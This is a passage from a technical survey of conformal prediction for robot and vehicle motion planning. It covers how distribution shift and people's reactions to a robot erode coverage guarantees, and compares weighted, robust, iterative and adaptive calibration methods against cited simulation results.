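### How much coverage a shift can cost

Although the guarantee fails under distribution shift, coverage doesn't necessarily collapse. The loss has a limit that depends on how much the scores change.

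Once engineers have fixed the radius C, coverage in the new place is the probability that a new score is at most C. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that any kind of shift affects the guarantee only by changing the distribution of scores. Faster walkers, busier streets or a new law matter only if they make the predictor's errors larger or smaller.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. "The score is at most C" is one such event, so its probability can differ between the old and new places by at most this distance, d. In the old place, the probability was at least 1 − α on average over calibration sets. In the new place, therefore,

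coverage ≥ 1 − α − d.

This version applies when the new case is independent of the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result that also allows cases to depend on one another. For each calibration case, it measures the total variation distance between the distributions of the full list of K + 1 scores before and after swapping that case with the new one. Coverage falls by at most the sum of these distances divided by K + 1. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so the loss is zero.

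Barber and colleagues also give a simpler bound for independent cases, based on the distance between individual cases, but it is up to twice as large. The direct argument above avoids the factor of 2 when all the calibration cases come from one distribution.

In the example, moving from 5 to 30 percent runners changes the make-up of the crowd by 25 percentage points, so d is at most 0.25 and coverage should be at least 65 percent. Actual coverage was 70 percent. For a shift as severe as the race, where d could be as high as 0.95, the bound is useless because coverage could fall to zero without violating it.

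Measuring the distance between scores instead of trajectories can make the bound much tighter. For example, driving on the left instead of the right changes almost every trajectory, but the constant-speed predictor had nearly the same typical errors in Boston and Singapore. The bound can be tighter still because only events of the form "the score is at most C" matter. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference in probability among these events and is never larger than d.

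However, even a small shift can raise the bound on the failure rate well above its original value. Suppose 1 percent of pedestrians behave in a completely new way and the robot's trip takes it through a crowd of 20. If the unusual pedestrians are spread at random, the chance that the crowd contains at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If the theorem originally guaranteed a failure rate of at most 5 percent, it would now guarantee only a rate of at most about 23 percent. The actual rate could be much lower, since the unusual pedestrians might be nowhere near the robot.

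Real data can drift enough to reduce coverage substantially. On records of electricity use in Australia, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of standard conformal prediction stayed far below its 90 percent target for a substantial period. The method computes its radius only once, so it cannot detect such a change by itself. Guo and colleagues note this problem for robots in crowds and instead update the radius during operation.

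The bound is hard to use before a robot starts work in a new place, mainly because nobody knows d, the size of the shift. Estimating d requires scores from the new place, and each score requires a record of what someone there did after the forecast. Engineers who had enough of these records could recalibrate the radius and would not need the bound. Otherwise, they have to assume a value for d.

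## Prediction regions widened in advance for a known amount of shift

Engineers often know something about a shift before a robot starts work. If they know that the new path has more runners, for example, weighted conformal prediction can use the share of runners there. Robust conformal prediction needs only an assumed limit on how far behaviour differs from the calibration data, and widens the prediction region enough for every shift within that limit.

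### Reweighting the calibration data

Tibshirani and colleagues give each calibration case a weight w(X), the probability of its input X in deployment divided by the probability of X in the calibration data. The software computes the radius for a new person as follows:

1. It computes the weights of all the calibration cases and of the new person, and divides each by their total so that they add up to 1.
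2. It sorts the calibration scores and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest score.
3. The score at which the sum reaches 1 − α is the radius. If the sum never gets that far, the radius is infinite.

In the example of walkers and runners, each runner has a weight of 6 and each walker a weight of about 0.74. Among 1,000 calibration cases, the 950 walkers have a total weight of 700 and the 50 runners a total of 300, which matches the crowd at the sports ground. The old circle contained only 70 percent of this weight, so the radius grows until the circle contains 90 percent. Even if the larger circle contains every walker, it must also contain at least two thirds of the runners to reach 90 percent.

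Weighting makes the calibration data less informative, because a few cases matter much more than the rest. Tibshirani and colleagues use a rule of thumb for the effective number of cases, (Σw)² / Σw², which gives about 430 for these 1,000. The new person's own weight also affects the radius. At the failure probability of 1/600 per step in Lindemann and colleagues' driving simulation, a runner's radius would be infinite with fewer than about 3,600 calibration cases, compared with 599 without weights. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with a largest weight of 21, where some statistical bounds treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller.

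Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to create a known shift and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Average coverage was 82.2 percent without weights and 90.8 percent with the true weights, against a target of 90 percent.

Engineers rarely know the true weights, but they can estimate them by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). In the wing experiment, estimated weights gave 91.0 percent coverage, but each input had only five numbers, while eight past positions of a single pedestrian make sixteen. One type of classifier also sometimes gave an input a probability of 1, which would have made its weight infinite, so the researchers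 had to cap the probabilities. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) derives limits on the actual failure rate when the weights are estimated, but these limits depend on how wrong the estimates are.

The classifier needs only inputs from the new place, not outcomes. This is a major advantage in medicine, where an outcome may take years. It matters much less for a robot, because the recordings that supply the inputs usually also show where each pedestrian went next, so engineers can recalibrate directly. Weighting seems most useful when engineers have only rough information, such as a count of how many runners use a path.

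### Changes that past motion does not reveal

The weighted method assumes that people in a given situation behave as before, and that only the mix of situations changes. If the extra runners instead walk normally until they suddenly run for a bus, their past positions look just like those of walkers, so the inputs are no different from before. Every weight is then 1, the radius stays the same, and coverage falls to 70 percent, as it would without the correction.

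Weights also can't help with kinds of motion missing from the calibration data. If nobody in the data rode an electric scooter, the formula divides by zero for a scooter rider. *KMM-CP* (2026) lists as one condition of the method that any input that can occur in deployment must also be possible in the calibration data.

### Covering every shift up to a given size

Robust conformal prediction avoids both problems by making no assumption about which people or situations change. A shift with a total variation distance of ε lowers coverage by at most ε, so in the simplest version engineers use the (1 − α + ε) quantile of the calibration scores instead of the (1 − α) quantile. Coverage is then at least 1 − α + ε before the shift and at least 1 − α after it. For a 90 percent target and a total variation distance of up to 0.05, the radius is roughly the 95th percentile of the calibration errors.

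The radius becomes infinite once ε reaches α, the share of misses the target allows. A total variation distance of ε allows a share ε of people to end up arbitrarily far from their forecast positions. If that share is larger than α, no finite circle is large enough.

In the example, coverage fell by 20 percentage points, so ε must be at least 0.20, which exceeds the α of 0.10. This method therefore has no finite region that keeps 90 percent coverage, although the weighted method produced one. The method tolerates even less shift when planning a whole trip. If the failure probability is 1/600 per step, a shift of 0.17 percentage points in the errors at that step makes the radius infinite.

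*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses other measures of shift, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is large if rare events become common, and infinite if impossible events become possible. A limit on it therefore restricts how many people's prediction errors can change from small ones to ones that hardly ever occurred in the calibration data.

Suppose that a circle contains a share β of the old errors and a share z of the new ones. The divergence between the two distributions is then at least

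z · ln(z/β) + (1 − z) · ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

Engineers choose a limit ρ on the divergence, set z to the target coverage 1 − α, and find the β above 1 − α at which this expression equals ρ. They then use the β quantile of the calibration scores, with a small correction for the limited number of calibration cases. Coverage in the new setting can fall below the target only if the divergence exceeds ρ.

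The move to the sports ground has a divergence of 0.3 · ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.7 · ln(0.70/0.95), or about 0.324. For a 90 percent target, β is then about 0.9985, and the method needs about 650 calibration cases to give a finite radius. With 99 cases, it could cover a divergence of at most about 0.14. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the method to forecast whether a system will violate its requirements, and notes the same kind of limit.

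The table compares the methods on the example, assuming that past motion reveals who is running.

| Method | What engineers must know | Share of calibration errors the circle must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing about the shift | 90% |
| Weighted | How much more common each input becomes | At most 98.3% |
| Robust, Kullback–Leibler | Divergence is at most 0.324 | 99.85% |
| Robust, total variation | Distance is at most 0.25 | No finite circle |

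The Kullback–Leibler circle is larger than the weighted one because it also covers shifts of the same size that are more harmful. But it still works if the runners look like walkers until they bolt, because it depends only on how the errors change.

A Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the errors move. In its strictest form, a distance of r metres means that the old errors can be paired with the new ones so that no pair differs by more than r. Adding r to the region's radius is then enough to preserve coverage, and the region stays finite however many people change their behaviour. It may still be too large to use. In the nuScenes test in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the 90th-percentile error was 20.2 metres for vehicles driving straight and 29.7 metres for turning ones. Restoring 90 percent coverage by this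 method would mean adding at least 9.5 metres to the radius of a circle already about as wide as a junction.

### Where the limit comes from

All these guarantees hold only if the shift is no larger than a stated limit, so their value depends on how well that limit is chosen. Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating it from the calibration data. Their procedure looks for sizeable groups of similar inputs with unusually large errors, finds a radius that would cover those groups, and works out how large a shift that radius protects against. They call this well motivated but heuristic. In the example, it could find the runners and choose a circle large enough for them, provided that past motion reveals who they are, but it could not find a kind of behaviour that nobody recorded.

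Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, derive the limit on shift by assuming smoothness. They divide the possible situations at a pedestrian crossing into small cells and assume that the distribution of forecast errors changes by at most L, in total variation distance, for each unit of distance between two situations. The shift within a cell is then at most L times the cell's width. This product must stay below the allowed failure probability, which was 15 percent in their simulations.

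The simulated car collided with pedestrians in about 3.5 percent of runs when L was zero, which gives the standard method. As the researchers raised L, the regions grew and the collision rate fell to 0.3 percent. These results show that wider margins prevented collisions in their simulator, but not that any particular L is correct. They acknowledge that behaviour can change sharply, for example when a pedestrian stops yielding and starts to cross. L would then have to be very large or the cells very small, and small cells need a lot of data. The researchers had 200,000 calibration samples, which came from a simulator.

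### The Delft thesis

Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tried to estimate the shift while the car was driving. Lindemann was one of the supervisors, and the thesis extends the planner of Lindemann and colleagues to drivers who react to the robot. For each nearby vehicle, the software does the following:

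1. It compares the vehicle's actual position with earlier forecasts, and flags the vehicle as an outlier if the error exceeds a threshold.
2. For a flagged vehicle, it takes the errors R from the calibration data and inflates them to R′ = R / (1 − γ · exp(−d²/2h²)), where d is the distance between the two vehicles.
3. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between R′ and R.
4. It widens the vehicle's prediction region to cover every shift with a divergence up to that estimate.

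The outlier test keeps the regions small around vehicles that behave as forecast. In ordinary traffic with a target of 80 percent coverage, it should flag about 20 percent of vehicles, but with the standard threshold it flagged only 17 percent. Prashar suspected that a few very large calibration errors had pushed the threshold up. A version that gives such errors less influence flagged 21 percent.

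The constants γ and h were set by hand to 0.2 and 8. With these values, the errors are at most 25 percent larger when the vehicles are almost touching, and about 14 percent larger at 8 metres. The estimated divergence therefore depends on how close a flagged vehicle is, not on what its driver has done. A driver who brakes to let the robot in and one who accelerates to block it at the same distance get the same estimate.

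If the inflation formula were right, engineers could multiply the radius by the same factor without using the divergence. The divergence extends the protection to other shifts of equal size, but the method doesn't show that real shifts are that small.

If engineers could show that the divergence estimate is too low at most 5 percent of the time, an 80 percent guarantee would become a 75 percent guarantee, because in the worst case the two failure probabilities add up. The thesis provides no such figure. Its estimator converges to the true divergence between two samples, but here the formula produces one of those samples. The outlier test is another problem because it flags vehicles that the predictor has just got wrong. These may well remain harder to forecast than the randomly picked vehicle that the theorem covers.

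Prashar tested the planner in a traffic simulator with 100 scenes from the nuScenes dataset. To create unfamiliar behaviour, Prashar changed the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20 percent and added new vehicles near the robot every four seconds. In the table, failures are the share of time steps the robot spent in a collision or off the road.

| Planner | Coverage (target 80%) | Average region size | Average minimum distance | Failures |
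|---|---|---|---|---|
| No widening | 70% | 0.50 m | 0.27 m | 22% |
| Widening for outliers, standard threshold | 78% | 0.52 m | 0.39 m | 19.3% |
| Widening for outliers, adjusted threshold | 77% | 0.52 m | 0.39 m | 16% |
| Always widened | 93% | 0.73 m | 0.43 m | 24% |

Selective widening recovered most of the lost coverage with only slightly larger regions, and kept the robot further from other vehicles. But coverage still fell short of the target, so the experiment does not support treating the 80 percent figure as a guarantee. The planner could also break its safety constraint for a penalty, and did so about 20 percent of the time, although the theory requires the constraint to always hold. It is unclear how many collisions the method prevented, because the failure rate also includes driving off the road.

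### Synthetic errors for the conditions at hand

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) reduce the shift before widening the regions. They assume that behaviour depends on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density, and train a generative model to learn how forecast errors vary with it. In operation, the robot measures this quantity, generates synthetic errors for the measured value, and calibrates on them. The extra margin then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic and real errors.

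They tested this in an ORCA simulator with a robot and two other agents in a two-lane corridor. The observable quantity was the agents' average sideways speed. They trained the generative model on five sets of conditions and kept another five for testing. When the robot planned its whole route at the start, both the standard method and synthetic calibration without a margin led to safety violations. With the margin, coverage met its 90 percent target and the robot was almost always safe in all ten sets. When the robot kept updating its plan, it avoided many collisions even where coverage was poor, so the margin made less difference.

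The paper gives two ways to estimate the size of the remaining shift. One compares the synthetic errors with errors from a few deployment trajectories. The other bounds the generative model's inaccuracy, which also requires some deployment data. For conditions without any data, it uses data from the most similar conditions available. Four of the five unseen sets lay between sets used in training, so the experiment mostly tests interpolation. It does not show what happens if pedestrians behave outside the recorded range, and the researchers leave reactions to the robot for future work.

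### Worst-case reachable sets

Engineers can avoid estimating a shift by planning for everything that other agents are physically able to do. A forward reachable set contains every position an agent could reach within a given time. If a pedestrian can move at no more than 3 metres per second, the set after t seconds is a circle of radius 3t metres around their current position. This method needs no calibration data or assumptions about habits or intentions. It still holds if someone suddenly starts running, and fails only if they exceed the assumed limit or the robot's sensors are wrong.

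The circle's radius grows to 6 metres after two seconds and 15 after five. The pedestrian who stepped out of a shop 5 metres ahead of the delivery robot could reach it within two seconds, even if the robot stood still. The robot can therefore guarantee only that it will have stopped before any contact. Suppose it moves at 1 metre per second and takes one second and half a metre to stop. A pedestrian can cover 3 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking whenever anyone in front is within about 3.5 metres, and it would hardly move on a busy pavement.

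Prashar notes in a review of earlier work that forward reachable sets often leave no feasible plan over longer periods. Backward reachable sets are less restrictive. They start from a collision and work back to the situations in which the robot could no longer avoid it, even by responding as the other agent moves. A pedestrian 5 metres away then matters only if the robot could not get out of the way in time. But the calculation has to consider all the agents' movements together, which Prashar describes as often computationally intractable.

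### The freezing robot problem

When prediction regions block every route, the planner finds no acceptable path and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem. Suppose two people stand 3 metres apart and the robot's centre must stay at least 0.6 metres from each person's prediction region. The robot can pass between them if the radius of each region is at most 0.9 metres. Increasing the radius from 0.8 to 1 metre closes the gap.

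Better forecasts make the regions smaller, but the robot may still get stuck in a dense crowd. People move through dense crowds using gaps that open only when others make room for them. A planner that ignores its own effect on people doesn't plan to use these gaps, so it can get stuck where a person would walk through. Relying on people to make room would get the robot moving again, but it would also bring back the risk of colliding with someone who doesn't.

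Freezing can be dangerous as well as inconvenient. Stopping is usually harmless for a delivery robot on a pavement, but may not be for a car in a traffic lane. In Prashar's simulations, the planner that always widened its regions had the best coverage and kept the greatest distance from other vehicles, but also had the highest failure rate. When there were vehicles on both sides, the large regions left so few paths that it often drove off the road.

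## Behaviour that changes in response to the robot

Increasing the safety radius widens the prediction regions and changes the robot's path. People nearby may respond to the new path by moving differently, which can change the radius the robot needs. This interaction-induced shift can make the radius wrong even if the robot never leaves the street where engineers calibrated the radius.

### Calibrating a bold car with data from a cautious one

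Suppose a self-driving car stays outside a circle of radius r metres around each pedestrian's forecast position, and 90 percent of pedestrians stay within 1.2 − 0.3r metres of the forecast. Engineers record pedestrians around a car with r = 2 and find that a radius of 0.6 metres would have been enough to contain 90 percent of them. If they shrink the radius to 0.6, the car drives closer to people, who step further aside, and the radius needed rises to 1.02 metres. The calibration was correct for how pedestrians behaved when r was 2, but it is wrong for the same pedestrians once the car drives closer to them.

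The engineers could recalibrate with the bolder car and set the radius to 1.02 metres. After a few more rounds, the radius would settle at about 0.92 metres, just large enough for the behaviour it produces. But the car would have driven a whole round with a radius far too small.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured the effect in simulations of vehicles that avoid each other using MPC. They calibrated prediction regions once, on recordings of vehicles that planned without a safety margin, and then had vehicles plan with those regions. For comparison, they divided the same number of calibration trajectories among four rounds and recalibrated after each. Only the ego agent used the regions in the two-vehicle simulations, but all the vehicles used them in the three-vehicle simulations.

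| Vehicles | Calibration | Misses allowed | Forecasts missed | Collisions | Reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Once | 15% | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeated | 15% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Three | Once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three | Repeated | 10% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |

With two vehicles, calibrating once made the regions much too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Without margins, 43 percent of tests had ended in a collision, so the recordings probably contained a lot of late dodging that stopped once the robot kept its distance. With three vehicles, four times as many positions as allowed fell outside the regions. The other vehicles strayed about three times as far from their direct paths as they had without margins, which probably made them harder to forecast. Calibrating once can therefore make a robot too cautious or not cautious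 enough, and it is hard to tell which beforehand.

### Adding the largest possible reaction to the radius

Robust conformal prediction can cover a shift if engineers know a limit on its size, which the Delft thesis estimated with a hand-set formula. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead derive the limit from how much the robot is about to change its plan. Their method runs in episodes:

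1. The robot starts with a radius r that is large enough to be safe, and computes a plan.
2. It carries out the same plan many times, and engineers record how the other agents move.
3. The engineers calibrate on these runs, scoring each by the largest distance between an agent's forecast and true positions at any time. The result, q, is the radius that this plan needed.
4. They set the new radius to q plus the furthest that the change of plan could move anyone.
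5. The robot computes a new plan with the new radius and returns to step 2.

Each distance in step 3 covers a whole run, so the engineers don't have to divide the failure probability among time steps the way Lindemann and colleagues did. They choose a slightly higher rank than usual for q so that they can be 95 percent confident that the particular runs they recorded give at least 90 percent coverage. With 1,000 runs, q is the 939th smallest distance instead of roughly the 900th.

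Step 4 still seems circular, because the change of plan depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues get around this with two constants. One, β, is the furthest that anyone's trajectory can move for each unit of change in the robot's actions. The other, L, is the most that the robot's actions can change for each metre of change in the radius. Their product, κ = βL, limits how far people can move for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius is therefore large enough if

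r_new ≥ q + κ · |r_new − r|.

If q is smaller than the current radius, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In the example with the cautious car, κ is 0.3, and the formula gives (0.6 + 0.3 × 2) / 1.3, or 0.92 metres. The car reaches the right radius in one step and never drives with one that is too small. One step is enough because the pedestrians in this example react as strongly as the limit allows. If they reacted less, the new radius would be larger than necessary, and later episodes would shrink it further.

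If q is larger than the current radius, the radius has to grow to (q − κr) / (1 − κ). This works only if κ is below 1. Otherwise, each metre added to the radius could make people stray at least another metre, so enlarging the radius would never make it large enough.

In the researchers' test with quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, the ego drone started with a radius of 8 metres, the recorded runs gave a q of about 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The new radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. This is 4.18 metres smaller than the old radius, so the other drones might stray up to 0.6 × 4.18 = 2.51 metres further from their forecasts. Adding this to the original 1.31 metres gives 3.82 metres, which equals the new radius.

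By the fifth update, the radius had fallen to about 1.02 metres. It could not have fallen below 1.31 if q had stayed at that value, so the other drones must have become easier to forecast as the ego drone's plan changed. A drone calibrated only on the first, very cautious flights would have kept an unnecessarily large margin.

### A reacting pedestrian and five drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues ran two simulated tests, both with a 90 percent coverage target. In one, a car drives towards a goal for five seconds and tries to stay at least 0.8 metres from a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 metres per second and is also pushed away from the car, at 0.5 metres per second when the car is 1 metre away and at up to 1 metre per second when it is closer. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor, which forecasts that the pedestrian will keep walking straight.

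With the robust rule, the radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 metres. Coverage stayed at the target throughout, and the car's plans became more efficient. Two methods that measured q only once kept a radius of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage was close to zero. Another method recalibrated in every episode but made no allowance for the change of plan. Its coverage also fell to nearly zero in the early episodes, then recovered as the radius settled.

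Coverage fell this far partly because the simulated pedestrians all react the same way. Random variation moves them only about 11 centimetres in each direction over the five seconds, so once the typical reaction exceeds the radius, almost all of them end up outside it. Real pedestrians vary more, so coverage would probably fall less abruptly with them.

In the other test, the ego drone flew among five others whose avoidance policies had been trained jointly. The robust rule kept coverage above 90 percent, and its score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, the best of the four methods tested. However, no method had a collision, including those that calibrated only once. The researchers explain that the drones had learned to fly among others that also avoid collisions, so a change in the ego drone's plan hardly affected them. The wide margins may also have helped, since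 drones collided only if they came within about 12 centimetres of each other, and the prediction regions were at least 1 metre in radius.

The drone test also has a statistical weakness. The researchers calculated q separately for each of the five drones and used the largest value. This limits each drone's chance of leaving its region to the intended level, but the chance that at least one of the five leaves can be higher, because different drones may leave in different runs. If the chance is 10 percent for each drone, the chance that at least one leaves could reach 50 percent. Lindemann and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the largest error among all the pedestrians before calibrating.

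The pedestrian test is therefore the better evidence for the method. It shows that accounting for a reaction to the robot can preserve coverage that would otherwise be lost, at least when a single simulated pedestrian reacts smoothly and predictably.

### Lost coverage and lost safety

The pedestrian in this test moves away from the car, so coverage near zero does not mean a crash in almost every run. The forecast places them closer to the car's path than they usually end up, so most misses are in the safe direction. A pedestrian who stepped towards the car, perhaps to wave it on, could leave the prediction region just as often and be in much more danger.

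Binny and Dixit's results with three vehicles show the same gap between coverage and safety. One-time calibration missed 40 percent of positions, but only about 2 percent of tests ended in a collision. All three vehicles were trying to avoid each other and kept replanning, so they could correct for most bad forecasts in time.

In other systems, losing coverage does mean losing safety. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example in which adding a calibrated margin turns a system that is always safe into one that is always unsafe. The system has to keep a quantity x above zero. The controller's model predicts that a positive command raises x, but it actually lowers x. The calibration runs use a small negative command, which keeps x above zero. With the calibrated margin added, the controller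 issues a large positive command, which drives x below zero.

Few robots have a model that is exactly backwards, but a milder version of this error seems possible in a crowd. A robot might swerve left to give a pedestrian more room just as the pedestrian dodges to the same side. A larger margin would only make the robot swerve further.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of cooperating robots and tests it in a less artificial case, a simulation of three ground robots and three drones moving in formation past obstacles. Without the allowance for the change in behaviour, coverage fell below its 90 percent target and more robots collided. The margins in this test covered errors in the robots' models of their own acceleration, not errors in forecasts of pedestrians, but the result still shows that the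 allowance can prevent collisions as well as missed forecasts.

### A safe start and a limit on reactions

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that engineers know a safe starting radius, and suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the robot might follow. This is easy for a drone with 8 metres of space around it. It may be impossible on a pavement, where circles that large would block every path and the guarantee would no longer hold.

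A starting radius that was too small would mainly endanger the people in the first episode. The guarantee for each later episode would still hold, because it depends on data from the previous episode and on the limit on reactions.

The limit on reactions matters more. If the engineers in the cautious-car example thought κ was 0.1 when it was 0.3, the formula would give a radius of 0.73 metres, but the pedestrians would need 0.98 metres. The software would give no warning until the car had driven with the smaller radius.

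The researchers' formula for β compounds the possible reaction at every time step, so its value grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For the pedestrian test, it gives a β of about 190, even for only positions at least 0.8 metres apart. By this estimate, changing the car's velocity by 1 metre per second could move the pedestrian 190 metres within five seconds. But the simulated pedestrian's reaction never exceeds 1 metre per second, so the pedestrian's positions under two different plans could differ by at most 10 metres in that time.

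Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious, and suggest estimating the constants from data. Engineers would try a range of radii, record how the plans and the other agents' trajectories change, and use the steepest change they find. The uncertainty in this estimate lowers the confidence in the final guarantee. Outside a simulator, engineers would also have to try small radii among real people before knowing that those radii were safe.

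A finite β also requires that small changes in the robot's plan cause only small changes in people's movements. Pedestrians at a kerb often decide either to cross or to wait. If a car approaches slightly more slowly, someone who would have waited may cross, and a few seconds later they are metres from where they would have been. Any β that covers this jump would be very large.

The robot's own plan can also change abruptly. If a pedestrian is straight ahead, a slightly larger radius may make the robot pass on the left instead of the right. L is then no longer a small constant, and the simple formula for the new radius may not hold. The researchers offer a slower alternative that computes the plan for each of several radii before the robot moves. This method doesn't require L, but it still requires β.

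### Fixed plans and repeated encounters

The main proof covers open-loop plans, in which the robot chooses its actions in advance and carries them out regardless of what the other agents do. Most of the planners described earlier replan several times a second. The drone in the second test adjusted its actions at every step, but it used only its own position and the fixed forecasts, not the other drones' actual positions. The 2026 follow-up extends the proof to controllers that respond to measurements while the robot is moving, but it deals with errors in a robot's model of its own motion and would need further work to cover pedestrians.

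A fixed plan also has to be repeated many times in the same situation. The pedestrian test used at least 20 episodes of 1,000 runs each, or at least 20,000 encounters. A fleet of robotaxis might collect that many at one busy crossing, but a single delivery robot would take a long time. Meanwhile, people's behaviour could change for other reasons. For example, they might get used to the robot and start stepping in front of it because it always stops. The method allows for people reacting to a new plan, but not for gradual changes in how they react to the old one.

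The 95 percent confidence also applies to each episode separately. Over 20 episodes, the 5 percent chances of an unlucky set of recordings could add up to 100 percent. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance that all 20 episodes meet the safety target unless engineers set a higher confidence level for each episode, which requires more data or a larger radius.

### How strong the feedback can be

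The guarantee for each episode holds even if the radius never settles, but a radius that keeps changing is inconvenient and may never become efficient. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius settles close to a stable value if κ is below 1/3 and the errors in measuring q stay small. The drone test used a κ of 0.6, so this theorem does not explain why the radius settled in that test.

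The proof suggests a reason. Apart from errors in measuring q, an update that shrinks the radius multiplies its distance from the stable value by at most 2κ/(1 + κ). With κ = 0.6, this factor is 0.75, so the radius gets closer each time. An update that enlarges the radius can multiply the distance by up to 2κ/(1 − κ), or 3 for the same κ. The theorem has to cover both kinds of update, but the drone started with a very large radius and mostly needed to shrink it. A robot that started with too small a radius could overshoot the stable value badly.

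Cherenson and Panagou used even larger constants in their formation test, 9.4 for the ground robots and 10.3 for the drones. At these values, the margins can shrink only slowly. If the data show that a margin is too small, no larger margin satisfies the rule, and the robots must return to their cautious starting values.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study feedback more generally, such as when a bank's lending rules affect who repays. They measure its strength by how far the data distribution moves, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the predictor. They prove that if this number is 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee coverage in every such setting once the system has settled, unless it allows prediction regions that contain every possible outcome. Below 1, the data needed increase with this number, to about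 4 times the usual amount at 0.5 and 100 times at 0.9.

Their number is not the same as κ, which compares distances in metres, so a κ of 0.6 does not imply any particular increase in data. But the result suggests that more recordings cannot always make up for strong feedback. Engineers may also have to make the robot's behaviour less sensitive to its own margins, for example by limiting how much the plan can change between updates.

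### Calibrating on simulated reactions

Another approach is to simulate people's reactions before the robot moves. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, alternate between planning and calibration within each planning cycle. The robot first plans as if its forecasts were perfect. The software then simulates a crowd reacting to that plan, measures the forecast errors, and uses them to set the radius for a new plan. It repeats this a few times. The robot carries out only the final plan, so early plans that are too bold are tested only in simulation.

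This approach is fast enough to run while the robot moves, with as few as two simulated episodes per calibration. It does not need a limit on human reactions or thousands of real encounters, but it does depend on the simulator reproducing how real people would react.

Huang and colleagues tested their interaction-aware method in 100 simulated scenes with 10 pedestrians, and compared it with an offline method calibrated on crowds without a robot. Coverage, the share of cases in which a pedestrian stayed inside the predicted regions for all five steps of a forecast, averaged 93 percent with the interaction-aware method and 85 percent with the offline method. Both exceeded the 75 percent that the theory required, so the offline method still met its guarantee. The robot reached the goal without a collision in 98 scenes with the interaction-aware method and 99 with the offline method. The better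 coverage did not produce a measurable gain in safety, perhaps because the simulated pedestrians were already good at avoiding the robot.

The formal guarantee is very weak in this test. It applies only if the loop converges, meaning that the final plan causes the same reactions as the one before it. Even then, the failure probabilities add up across pedestrians and time steps. With a 5 percent failure probability for each of 10 pedestrians at each of 5 steps, the total is 250 percent, so the theorem would hold even if every scene had a collision. Guaranteeing 90 percent safety for each forecast would require lowering the 5 percent to 0.2 percent, which would make the regions larger. The robot also sometimes found no acceptable plan and reused an old one, and the guarantee no longer applies if it does so for longer than the 1.25 seconds covered by the forecast.

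Stopping before the loop converges can be risky. Binny and Dixit's method also recalibrates repeatedly and guarantees safety only once the behaviour has settled. In their test with two vehicles, the collision rate rose from 0 to 6.5 percent after the second calibration, then fell to 0.5 percent after the fourth. With three vehicles, the regions seemed to settle but started changing again when calibration continued. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' rule is designed to prevent such unsafe intermediate rounds, which matters much more when the rounds involve real people.

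The main weakness of Huang and colleagues' test is that ORCA controlled the pedestrians in both the calibration simulator and the test scenes. The software therefore had an almost perfect model of how the test pedestrians would react. Huang and colleagues think this is why one round of calibration worked about as well as ten, and they expect real crowds to need more rounds. But if real people follow different rules, more rounds in the same simulator would only fit the plan more closely to the wrong reactions. A more demanding test would calibrate on ORCA pedestrians and then add some to the test scenes who don't react to the robot because they are looking at their phones.

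## Prediction regions adjusted during operation

A robot can also adjust its prediction regions while it moves, using its recent errors in predicting the people around it. These errors come from real reactions to the robot's actual path, so engineers don't need to simulate human behaviour or assume a limit on how far it differs from the training data. But the regions grow only after predictions have started to fail, and the robot may then have less than a second to avoid a collision.

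### The update rule

The basic method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data that change over time in unknown ways. As in split conformal prediction, the radius is a high quantile of past nonconformity scores, but here the quantile moves. Engineers choose a target share of misses, δ. The software keeps a working error level, δ_t, which usually starts at δ, and uses the (1 − δ_t) quantile of the scores as the radius. Once it has observed where the person went, it sets

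δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

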